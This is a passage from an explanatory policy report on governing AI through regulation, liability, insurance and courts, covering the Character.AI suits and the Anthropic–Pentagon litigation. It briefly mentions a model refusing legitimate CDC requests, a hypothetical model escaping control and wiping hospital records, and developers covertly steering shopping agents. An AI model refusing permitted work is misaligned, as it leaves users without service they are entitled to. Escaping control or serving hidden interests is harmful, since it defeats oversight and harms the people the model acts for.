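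Both results come from privacy law. The best-known investment figure for the AI Act is a forecast by the Center for Data Innovation, reported by Tech Monitor, that the Act would reduce European AI investment by 20%. A Commission official rejected the forecast as flawed. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*), so nobody can yet measure how complying with them affects investment. Investors may react before then, however, since deals for consumer-facing ventures had already declined between the GDPR's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018.

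### Other reasons for Europe's lag

In early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the EU that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital regulations (The Regulatory Review, *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, 2025). The best-known response to this view is legal scholar Anu Bradford's *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), which argues that American technology companies owe their lead to more basic features of the American legal and economic system. Europe has shallower capital markets, a market still divided by national borders, and more trouble attracting talent from abroad.

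Jia and colleagues think the GDPR was costly, but they supply some of the best numbers for Bradford's case. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. If the GDPR had reduced European venture investment by 26% throughout the decade, investment without the law would have been about 0.27% of GDP, still far below 0.7%. That assumption overstates the GDPR's effect, because the law applied for only part of the decade.

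Market fragmentation is expensive too. The 2021 impact assessment estimated that registering for value added tax across the EU costs a company €80,000–90,000 a year, more than ten times its estimate of the compliance cost for one high-risk AI system. Compliance is still a noticeable expense for a company that has to pay both, but a government that wants more start-ups might begin by reducing the cost of VAT registration.

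Regulation could still do harm without being the main cause of the gap, so Bradford's explanation and the venture capital studies can both be right. The causes may also make each other worse. If Europe has too little capital of its own, it depends on American investors, who seem to have been the most sensitive to the new rules. The same law might then do more damage in Europe than in California. Jia and colleagues add that foreign investors also bring advice and contacts, and that promising start-ups may move abroad to be near them.

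A country can have both strict rules and a strong technology industry, but an individual rule may still force a choice between a little more protection and a few more products. Calling the choice between oversight and innovation a "false choice" is therefore slightly misleading.

### Can rules encourage innovation?

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that some regulations, such as environmental ones, can increase innovation by making companies look for improvements they had overlooked. For example, a vendor that has to test its hiring tool for bias might discover that the tool gives higher scores to applicants who use certain fonts, and correcting this would help employers choose better employees.

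Even if such improvements pay for themselves, companies may not find them without a law. One possible reason is that employers can't easily tell a good hiring tool from a bad one, so a vendor gets no reward for spending money on quality. A mandatory test with published results would help employers tell the difference, but requiring vendors to fill in forms that no customer reads would not.

The evidence outside AI is mixed. Aghion and colleagues cite research finding that American state laws protecting employees from dismissal increased innovation, perhaps because people put more into a project when their employer can't fire them and keep the proceeds. Another study of the same laws found that productivity and employment fell. Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), in *Governance at a Crossroads*, propose a market of private auditors to check AI systems. That would create new firms and perhaps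 better testing methods, but some of the auditing industry's growth would simply be spending on compliance.

Rules might also help innovation by increasing trust. In March 2020 a market research firm predicted that sales of facial recognition would grow by 14.5% a year. Three months later, after claims that the technology was discriminatory, IBM stopped selling it, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The 2021 impact assessment uses this case to argue that unregulated markets can suffer a backlash. A pragmatist could reply that the companies corrected themselves without a new law. The assessment's better example is hospitals, which were slow to use AI to diagnose COVID-19 from scans because they were reluctant to rely on uncertified technology. Certification might have sped up adoption there.

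Two anecdotes don't show that ethical oversight raises adoption in general, and surveys rarely answer the question because they measure attitudes, not adoption. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults and found that concern about AI was related to their experience with tools like ChatGPT, their trust in science and their support for precaution. The earlier surveys it reviews mostly found that people who know more about AI view it more favourably. So people may come to trust AI mainly by using it, in which case a rule that delays products could also delay trust.

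### When lost investment is a loss to society

Even a large fall in investment does not show that people are worse off. Suppose investors would put €10 million into a company that sells location data and get back €12 million. If the company would do €5 million of harm to the people it tracks, a rule that stops the investment costs the investors €2 million but leaves society €3 million better off. If the harm would be only €1 million, the rule leaves society €1 million worse off. A study of venture capital would record the same €10 million decline in both cases.

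Lev-Aretz and a co-author argue that the mix of innovations a market produces may not be the best one for society, so sweeping claims about regulation and innovation are futile and the design of the rule is crucial. Some investment also moves elsewhere. An American investor who avoids a Berlin start-up may fund one in Boston, which is a loss for Germany but not necessarily for the world.

None of the GDPR studies puts a value on the privacy people gained, and Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that their figures exclude it. Apps became less intrusive after 2018, although they had already been moving that way. The European Commission's 2025 staff paper cites an estimate that the law has prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses from weak cybersecurity, supposedly only a small part of the benefit. It also cites a survey in which 96% of organisations said their spending on privacy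 was worthwhile, but the respondents were security and privacy professionals, who have an interest in giving that answer.

The general claim that oversight costs more than it saves is therefore the weakest part of the trade-off argument, though it may well be true of particular rules. Much depends on how many people a product affects. If a CV-screening tool ranks 50,000 applicants a year, a €7,000 compliance bill comes to 14 cents per applicant in the first year, so compliance would not need to prevent much discrimination to be worthwhile. If the vendor also has to set up a €330,000 quality system, the cost rises to nearly €7 per applicant, which is still defensible. For a specialist tool that ranks 500 applicants a year, the same total would come to €674 per applicant, and the vendor would probably give up.

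## How liability is meant to deter AI harm, and where it fails

A rule with a high fixed cost can drive a small vendor out of business. Liability has no such fixed cost, because a company that harms nobody pays no damages. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, and it can choose the cheapest way to do so.

Suppose a health chatbot's bad advice causes $500,000 of injury a year on average, and $100,000 of testing would prevent all of it. If the company has to compensate every victim in full, testing saves it $400,000, so it will test. No official has to know which tests work. But if victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the company expects to pay $50,000 and is better off not testing. Deterrence therefore depends on how many valid claims succeed, and claims can fail at every stage of a lawsuit.

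### A negligence claim, step by step

Negligence means injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. Och (2026) explains in *Negligence & AI* that American claimants like to sue for negligence because the claim is flexible and familiar to judges. They have to prove duty, breach, causation and loss.

In the earlier example, a man died of a heart attack after a chatbot told him to take an antacid. If a start-up built the chatbot on a frontier developer's model and sold it, his widow might sue both companies.

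She has to show that each of them owed her husband a duty of care. That is fairly easy to show for the start-up, which offered him health advice, but the developer never dealt with him and may not have known that the chatbot existed. American courts consider the relationship between the parties and how much control the defendant had. The widow doesn't need to know in advance who was responsible, since she can sue everyone in the chain and find out through discovery, when each side must hand over documents.

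In England the developer probably has a decent defence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges and lawyers, published a legal statement on AI harm in July 2026. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports its conclusion that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream. But people ask chatbots about chest pain every day, so the developer could hardly call this harm unforeseeable.

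Contracts often settle which company bears the cost. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a developer that excludes liability for a customer's particular use of its model and makes the customer responsible for testing. The widow did not sign that contract, so she can still sue the developer. But if the contract also lets the developer recover its losses from the start-up, the cost falls on the company less able to pay it.

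A company breaches its duty when it takes less care than a reasonable company would. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a defendant is careless if a precaution costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The health chatbot's testing costs $100,000 and prevents $500,000 of expected injury, so skipping it would be negligent. In a real case, nobody knows how much injury the testing would prevent. A surgeon's lawyer can call other surgeons to describe normal practice, but AI developers have no settled practice. Och expects courts to piece together a standard from industry habits, voluntary frameworks, expert witnesses and companies' own policies. Claimants can then use an ambitious safety policy against the company that wrote it. This gives companies some reason to promise less, though Och advises them to write realistic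 policies and follow them.

Causation may be the hardest step. The widow has to show that the chatbot's answer kept her husband at home, although its answers vary with the wording of the question and the developer may have updated the model since. She also has to show that a hospital would have saved him. Suppose prompt treatment saves four in ten men in his condition. A court that asks whether the advice *more likely than not* caused his death will reject the claim, and it will reject the same claim from every other family. If 100 men received this advice and stayed at home, about 40 died because of it, and the company pays for none of them. (Some American states avoid this result by compensating families for the lost chance of survival.)

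A death is an obvious loss, but it is much less clear what an applicant has lost if a hiring tool marked them down by a few points and they might not have got the job anyway. Courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel with little supervision, add to these difficulties. Negligence has never required anybody to intend the harm, so The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* overstates the problem when it describes tort law as traditionally requiring a clear link between human intent and the harmful outcome. A company can also be negligent without foreseeing exactly what its agent will do. Och explains that the question is often whether the company should have anticipated that general category of risk. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch likewise thinks tort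 law needs only targeted refinements, and compares the causation problems to those courts already handle in medical malpractice cases.

A more serious difficulty is that developers can influence an agent in ways its user never sees, for example by making a shopping agent favour shops that share revenue with them. Christina Lee, another legal scholar, calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that the law on agents gives courts no clear basis to impose duties on them. A bill by US Senator Mark Warner would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions, which would at least help claimants prove what happened.

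The Taskforce concluded that English law can deal with AI harm without a special statute. Its statement isn't law, but English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The Taskforce is probably right that a court can nearly always find some person or company that could be responsible. But liability deters harm only if victims win most of the cases they deserve to win. CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that the Taskforce's draft defined AI by its autonomy, by which it meant unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user. Each of these features makes a claim harder to prove.

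### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care. In most of the United States, a builder who blasts rock with dynamite pays for the neighbours' injuries even if the crew was careful. Product liability is a narrower version in which the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

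If victims always recover in full, a company has a financial reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost under either negligence or strict liability. The two rules differ in who bears the harm that remains. Suppose even a well-tested chatbot causes $200,000 of injury for every million users. Under negligence the victims bear that loss, so the company can ignore it when deciding how widely to release the product. Under strict liability the company pays, and it will withdraw a chatbot that earns less than $200,000 per million users. But developers don't capture all the benefits of their models, so charging them for all the harm could keep some useful products off the market.

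English law offers little strict liability for AI. Clyde & Co explain that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 would probably cover a smart fridge containing AI but not standalone software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software and AI systems as products, and applies to those put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Claimants in the EU would therefore have a much better chance of winning than those in England.

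The directive wouldn't help a woman whom a hiring tool had marked down for her age, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims, giving discrimination in recruitment as an example. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output.

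In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The withdrawal matters fairly little for physical injury, because the Product Liability Directive contains similar tools. Rejected job applicants can still use EU equality law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination. The difficult part is obtaining those facts, which the withdrawn directive would have helped applicants do.

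### When lawsuits work better than regulation

The four factors in Shavell's 1984 article on accidents help show where liability is likely to work. The table applies them to the three kinds of AI harm.

| | Harm to an identifiable person | Diffuse harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Companies (favours liability) | Companies, if they have looked (unclear) | Developers know the model, governments know the attackers (unclear) |
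| Can the company pay? | Usually (favours liability) | Usually (favours liability) | No (favours regulation) |
| Would anyone sue? | Often (favours liability) | Rarely (favours regulation) | Yes, if they survive and can trace the cause (unclear) |
| Which system is cheaper? | Courts, which act only when someone is hurt (favours liability) | A regulator, since each claim is tiny (favours regulation) | A regulator, since there are few developers to supervise (favours regulation) |

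For harm like the heart attack, all four factors favour liability, although the start-up may be unable to pay full damages. Liability works less well for the hiring tool. Suppose its bias costs 50,000 applicants an average of $20 each in expected earnings. The harm totals $1 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. A class action could combine the claims, but only after somebody had discovered the bias. A regulator that could demand one set of test results might find the bias in an afternoon.

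A company that can't pay for a disaster has much less reason to prevent one. This weakens what is often the best argument for leaving catastrophic risk to liability, which is that developers know more about the risk than others do. Their knowledge only helps if they have a reason to act on it.

### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. A precaution that costs $50 million would remove the risk, so society would gain $950 million. But the company can't lose more than the $1 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and it won't spend $50 million to avoid that.

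Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court awards against it. Strict liability doesn't solve the problem, because it makes a judgment easier to win but doesn't give the company more money to pay it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that the prospect of a government rescue also limits how much a company can lose.

A company worth more than $5 billion would pay for the precaution if it expected to lose the lawsuit. The leading frontier developers are worth far more than that, so liability can still give them some reason to prevent even very large harms. But much of their value rests on investors' hopes for future profits, and a disaster could destroy that value before any case reached court, leaving less to compensate victims.

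Liability also gives even a rich company too little reason to make a disaster smaller. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could limit the damage from $100 billion to $30 billion, perhaps by building a faster way to shut its model down. If the chance of disaster is 1%, this would save society $700 million on average, but it would save the developer nothing because either amount of damage would bankrupt it.

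### Character.AI

A company can become judgment-proof by causing less than $100 billion of harm. Character.AI let people chat with AI characters that could act as friends, therapists or romantic partners, and many of its users were children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024, alleging defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

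In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead and treated the app as a product under product liability law. According to Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents claimants, she dismissed the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not those against Google. The ruling was important for claimants because it let them argue that the app was defective without proving carelessness. She did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

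No court went on to decide either question in Garcia's case. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The families may well have received substantial compensation, but other developers learned little about what reasonable care requires.

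In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and the change took full effect in November. The lawsuits probably contributed, though regulators were also pressing the company to check users' ages. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), who sued the company in January, complained that the restriction covered only users who reported being under 18. The change also came more than a year after the first suit, although liability is supposed to encourage such safeguards before harm occurs.

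More families sued during 2026. On 12 October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

Character.AI's operating losses look like a bigger problem than the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It would probably have run out of money even if no one had sued. The remaining claimants now have to compete with other creditors for what is left.

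Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. At the December 2026 auction, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs bid just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of its technology and certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court had yet to approve the sales, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. A family that won $100 million in damages could perhaps have collected it in 2023, but by the end of 2026 the bids for everything the company had to sell totalled about half that. Google can still pay, so claimants have good reason to sue a start-up's wealthy partners if the law allows it.

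Bankruptcy also separates the assets from the lawsuits. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of claims as far as the law permits, so buyers get the technology while the claims stay with what remains of the old company. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) relays a Wired report that Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy for this reason. If that report is right, buyers can plan purchases to avoid liability. This further weakens deterrence, because founders and investors can expect a better price for a product if its victims can't sue the next owner.

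Public officials have tried to protect Character.AI's users by seeking to restrict or block the sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested. Later in November, 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026), they said the data included chats from 2.1 million American minors' accounts. Character.AI has since said that accounts of users under 18 won't pass to the buyer.

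### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a company's AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, courts should add punitive damages to what the company owes, reflecting the harm the disaster would have caused.

The $1 billion company in the earlier example might also have a 50% chance of a near miss, in which its model escapes control and wipes one hospital's records, doing $2 million of damage. The $50 million precaution would also prevent this. If a court would award an additional $100 million in punitive damages, the company's expected costs rise by $50 million to about $60 million, so the precaution becomes worth buying.

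That is enough to make this precaution worthwhile, but not to charge the company for the whole risk. Of the $1 billion in expected harm, $990 million would go unpaid. The court would have to award $1.98 billion, about twice what the company is worth, to recover that amount from a near miss that has a 50% chance of happening.

US law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $100 million is fifty times the hospital's loss. Judges would also have to estimate how likely the small accident was to become a huge one, and experts disagree most about this sort of probability. Companies would have a strong incentive to hide near misses, so the idea depends on reliable incident reporting. Some disasters may also come without warning. For example, a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen may succeed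 at the first attempt.

### When insurance makes companies safer

Compulsory insurance gets around the limit on what a company can pay. Suppose the law requires the $1 billion company to carry $10 billion of cover. Ignoring overheads, an insurer would charge $100 million if the company had skipped the precaution and nothing if it had taken it, so the company would spend the $50 million on the precaution. It wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily, because it would be paying $100 million to avoid an expected loss to itself of $10 million, while most of the benefit went to potential victims.

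This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. If it can't, it charges $100 million either way, and the company no longer saves even $10 million by being careful. People take less care when somebody else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard.

Insurers have ways to reduce it. They can make customers pay the first part of any loss, set premiums according to each customer's risk, inspect customers, refuse cover to those with poor safety practices, or fund safety research. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, collects examples of insurers doing this well and badly. Some have enforced private safety codes and lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have charged too little to win market share, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information from potential claimants.

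Trout argues that insurance could reduce harm most in catastrophic accidents that affect outsiders. If a product injures its own users, customers may leave, so the company already has a commercial reason to be careful. People who live near a power station that an AI system attacks are not the developer's customers, so they cannot put pressure on it by leaving.

Trout's preferred mandate would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. As a monopoly, the insurer would have no rivals to undercut. Members of a mutual also pay for one another's disasters, so each has a reason to check that the others are careful. The law would prohibit pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because the company would in effect be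 promising to pay itself. Trout considers a broad mandate with low coverage limits worse because it would mostly cover routine accidents, which companies already have good reasons to prevent.

Insurers would struggle to price AI catastrophe cover because they have no record of past AI catastrophes to work from. Claims for car crashes are spread out, but Clyde & Co warn that a defect in one widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers could partly make up for the missing records by testing the models themselves, but they would need access to unreleased models and staff who understood them, much as a safety regulator would. The government would still have to decide which risks the policy must cover and how much cover is enough.

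## What AI litigation shows about courts

Insurers need some idea of what courts will make companies pay for before they can price an insurance policy, and judges have yet to rule on many AI questions. Copyright suits are the best evidence of how courts handle AI because they began early and many of the claimants can afford good lawyers. If litigation is too slow for a claimant with the resources of the New York Times, it is probably also too slow for a rejected job applicant.

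To govern AI, a court must rule early enough to affect what companies do. It also needs power over the conduct in dispute and the independence to rule against a government or a very large industry.

### Delay and reliance

Most American copyright suits against AI developers depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider factors including why the defendant copied a work and whether the copying damages the market for it. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it was already fairly obvious that courts would have to decide whether developers may train models on copyrighted text.

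Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies and says they have resolved very little. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. By May 2026 the court's record had more than 1,300 numbered entries, including disputes over training data and the logs of millions of users' conversations, and the trial court still seemed far from a decision. In the first months of 2026 the record grew from entry 1,082, a request for some of Microsoft's chatbot logs, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition. By comparison, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion in the first quarter of that year.

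The delay matters because the industry keeps growing while the judges wait. Companies build products on the disputed practice, customers reorganise their work around those products, and investors put in more money. Lawyers call these commitments reliance interests. The amount that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in AI in 2026 would rank 25th in the world as a national GDP, between Sweden's and Argentina's.

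Most of the legal questions are close enough that a judge could write a plausible opinion either way. A judge who might have ruled against a few start-ups in 2023 will hesitate to rule against what is now a large industry. Wilf-Townsend concludes that delay has made courts more likely to favour whatever developers were already doing, and expects the Supreme Court to avoid AI cases for as long as it can.

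Delay doesn't always help AI companies, however. A hospital that can't tell whether it would be liable for an AI tool's mistakes may decide not to buy one. Wilf-Townsend thinks nobody can tell in advance who will benefit from slow courts.

### What judges have decided about training

William Alsup, one of two federal judges in California who ruled on AI training in June 2025, found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. He ruled about ten months after authors sued, so a judge can decide even a new question fairly quickly. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

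Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the other case, but said that copying books for training will often be illegal. The authors lost largely because they had produced too little evidence that Meta's models would hurt the market for their books.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is a weaker deterrent than its size suggests. Wilf-Townsend points out that Alsup imposed liability on a narrow theory of piracy, not for training itself, so a developer can avoid the same bill by buying its books. Anthropic was also taking in that much money roughly every four weeks by the spring of 2026.

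The first US appeals court to rule on whether AI training can be fair use sided with the copyright owner, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence in 2020 over a legal search tool that the start-up had built using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service write for court judgments. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* recounts how the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely refused in 2023 to decide the case without a trial, then revisited that decision in February 2025 and ruled mostly for Thomson Reuters. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026, after ROSS had gone out of business.

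After six years, the decision leaves the main question open. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*) and stressed that it did not concern generative AI, which produces new text or images. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argues on behalf of copyright owners that the reasoning still threatens chatbot developers.

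Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are few other ways to express the idea. Jamison and Chelle's *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (2026) points out that the ruling doesn't bind judges in California and New York, where many of the AI cases are.

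All this fits Wilf-Townsend's theory, but it would also fit judges who simply applied the law. A ruling against ROSS did the economy no harm, because no customers or investors depended on the company any longer. But ROSS had also used a competitor's work to build a rival product, which weakened its fair-use defense. A ruling against a developer the size of OpenAI that training itself was illegal would count against the theory, but no American court has made one yet. Wilf-Townsend is not arguing from self-interest, since the article suggests some sympathy for the fair-use side. The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is still thin.

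### Training abroad

Copyright law is territorial. British law covers copying in Britain and American law covers copying in the United States, so a developer can choose which law applies by choosing where to train a model.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London, alleging that it had copied Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) describes how the case narrowed. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned that claim. It also dropped its claims about the images the model produced, again for lack of evidence. It still had a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies that somebody else may have made. The High Court rejected that claim because the model did not store Getty's pictures. So the best-known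 British case on AI training ended without a ruling on whether training is legal.

This makes it surprising that a British minister has described copyright as a ban on frontier AI. At the Labour Party conference in September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the UK had effectively already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human control. Narayan's reasons were that the country lacks the data centres and energy, and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model there. Narayan therefore saw no need for a new bill.

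John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the position. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright but is unlikely to be a crime, and it is generally up to the owners to sue. A developer that trains on its own or licensed material breaks no copyright law. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing added that superintelligence has no legal definition and that there is no leading case on training with copyrighted work.

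Copyright acts more as a charge for using training data than as a ban on training. Copyright law would allow a developer that bought a licence for every document to train a model with any abilities, including the ability to hack into power stations. If copyright owners became more willing to sell licences, copyright would restrict training less, although the model would be just as dangerous.

There may already be a counterexample to the minister's claim. DWF's *AI safety and sovereignty* describes Lumen Sovereign, which Cosine, the company that developed it, presents as the UK's first sovereign frontier model. Cosine trained it entirely in Britain on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. Whether it contradicts the minister depends on what data Cosine used and whether "frontier" is more than a marketing term here.

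The claim about infrastructure is not much better. Narayan put Britain's data centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts, but the government's estimate was 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and capacity could reach between 3.3 and 6.3 gigawatts by 2030. This shortage is a poor substitute for a law because the government is trying to end it.

The law may well influence where companies train AI models. *Permission to Learn*, from the think tank Onward, notes that none of the most prominent language models are trained in the UK, and argues that copyright rules send developers to the United States, Japan and Singapore. Onward wants looser rules, and electricity prices could also explain where developers go. But if Onward is right, the rules have driven training out of Britain without making people there safer, because they can still use the same models.

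Parliament could apply British copyright rules to training that happens abroad whenever people in the UK can use the resulting model. Shemtov argues in *Against Extraterritorial Reach* that it should not. Such a law would have removed the obstacle that ended Getty's training claim, but a judge in London would have to find out how an American company assembled its data in America.

Territorial limits matter less for injuries, because if an American chatbot gives dangerous advice to a patient in Leeds, the harm happens in Leeds. These limits matter a great deal for preventing catastrophes, because a developer tests its model and guards the weights where its laboratories are, and it has to do both before anyone in Britain is hurt.

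### A fast check on government

Courts can act much faster when they think they have to. In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic that it must allow the military "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk to national security and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Three days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions, arguing that they were essential to national security.

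Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) suspended both the government-wide ban and the designation, but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from other suppliers. On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism of the government and had not given it a proper chance to respond first.

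The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and the company had to challenge that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. That case has gone badly for Anthropic.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Temporary relief | Granted in March | Refused in April |
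| Decision | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September) |

In April the Washington judges called the harm to Anthropic "relatively contained" and weighed it against the military's need for AI during an active conflict (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). In September the majority held that the Pentagon had acted reasonably, because a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation (opinion quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

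Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

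The majority's worry about reliability has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. But the San Francisco court found that the limits on military use were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used the model. The government also conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unpredictability is a reason to be careful with every supplier, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon blacklisted only one.

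For now, Anthropic is excluded from military contracts, but the wider ban remains blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still going in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

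The courts did check the government, but only partly. Even the quick injunction came too late to prevent all the damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to appeal.

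The San Francisco case was fast partly because the court had few facts to establish. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, and most of it was irrelevant by August because officials had abandoned their main argument. The New York Times case involves millions of conversations and a dispute about the future market for news. Most claims that an AI system has harmed someone will be more like the New York Times case, since they depend on how the system behaved and what would have happened without it. The seventeen days in San Francisco are therefore a poor guide to how long a court would need to decide whether a frontier model was safe.

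### The case for courts

Judges decide what happened to particular people, which is an advantage when nobody can predict how a technology will develop. Jamison and Chelle argue that case-by-case law adapts as technology changes and avoids locking in early assumptions. They find that American courts have mostly applied existing law to AI by focusing on the people and institutions behind it. *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, which concerned a hiring system that had screened out older applicants, ended in a settlement, and the lesson for employers was that they remain responsible when they use software. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over a chatbot's false statement after considering the context and the company's disclaimers.

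The hiring case is more encouraging than the copyright cases, but a federal agency brought it, so it is weak evidence of what applicants could do alone.

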